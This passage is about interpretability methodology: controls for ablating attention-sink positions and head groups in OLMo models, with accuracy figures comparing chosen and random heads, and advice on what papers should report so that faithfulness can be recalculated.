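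Controls show how much damage an ablation of the same size does elsewhere. For position 0, the controls are an ordinary position, ablated in the same way, and a second sink if the model has one. An ordinary position is an imperfect control because it receives much less attention. For heads, Xu compares each group with ten random groups of equal size from the same layers. In OLMo 1B, ablating the heads chosen for a task about continuing sequences such as the days of the week lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating random heads lowered it by 57.5 on average, so the 81-point drop is not decisive on its own. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating heads that attend to the answer lowered accuracy on the John and Mary task by only 18 points, but ablating random heads lowered it by just 0.5.

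A paper can report the choice in a few sentences. It should give the first token of each prompt, the positions where ablation replaced activations, where the replacement values came from, and whether attention could change afterwards. It should also give the unnormalized results for the full model, the circuit and the empty baseline, so that readers can recalculate faithfulness with a baseline that treats the sink differently.
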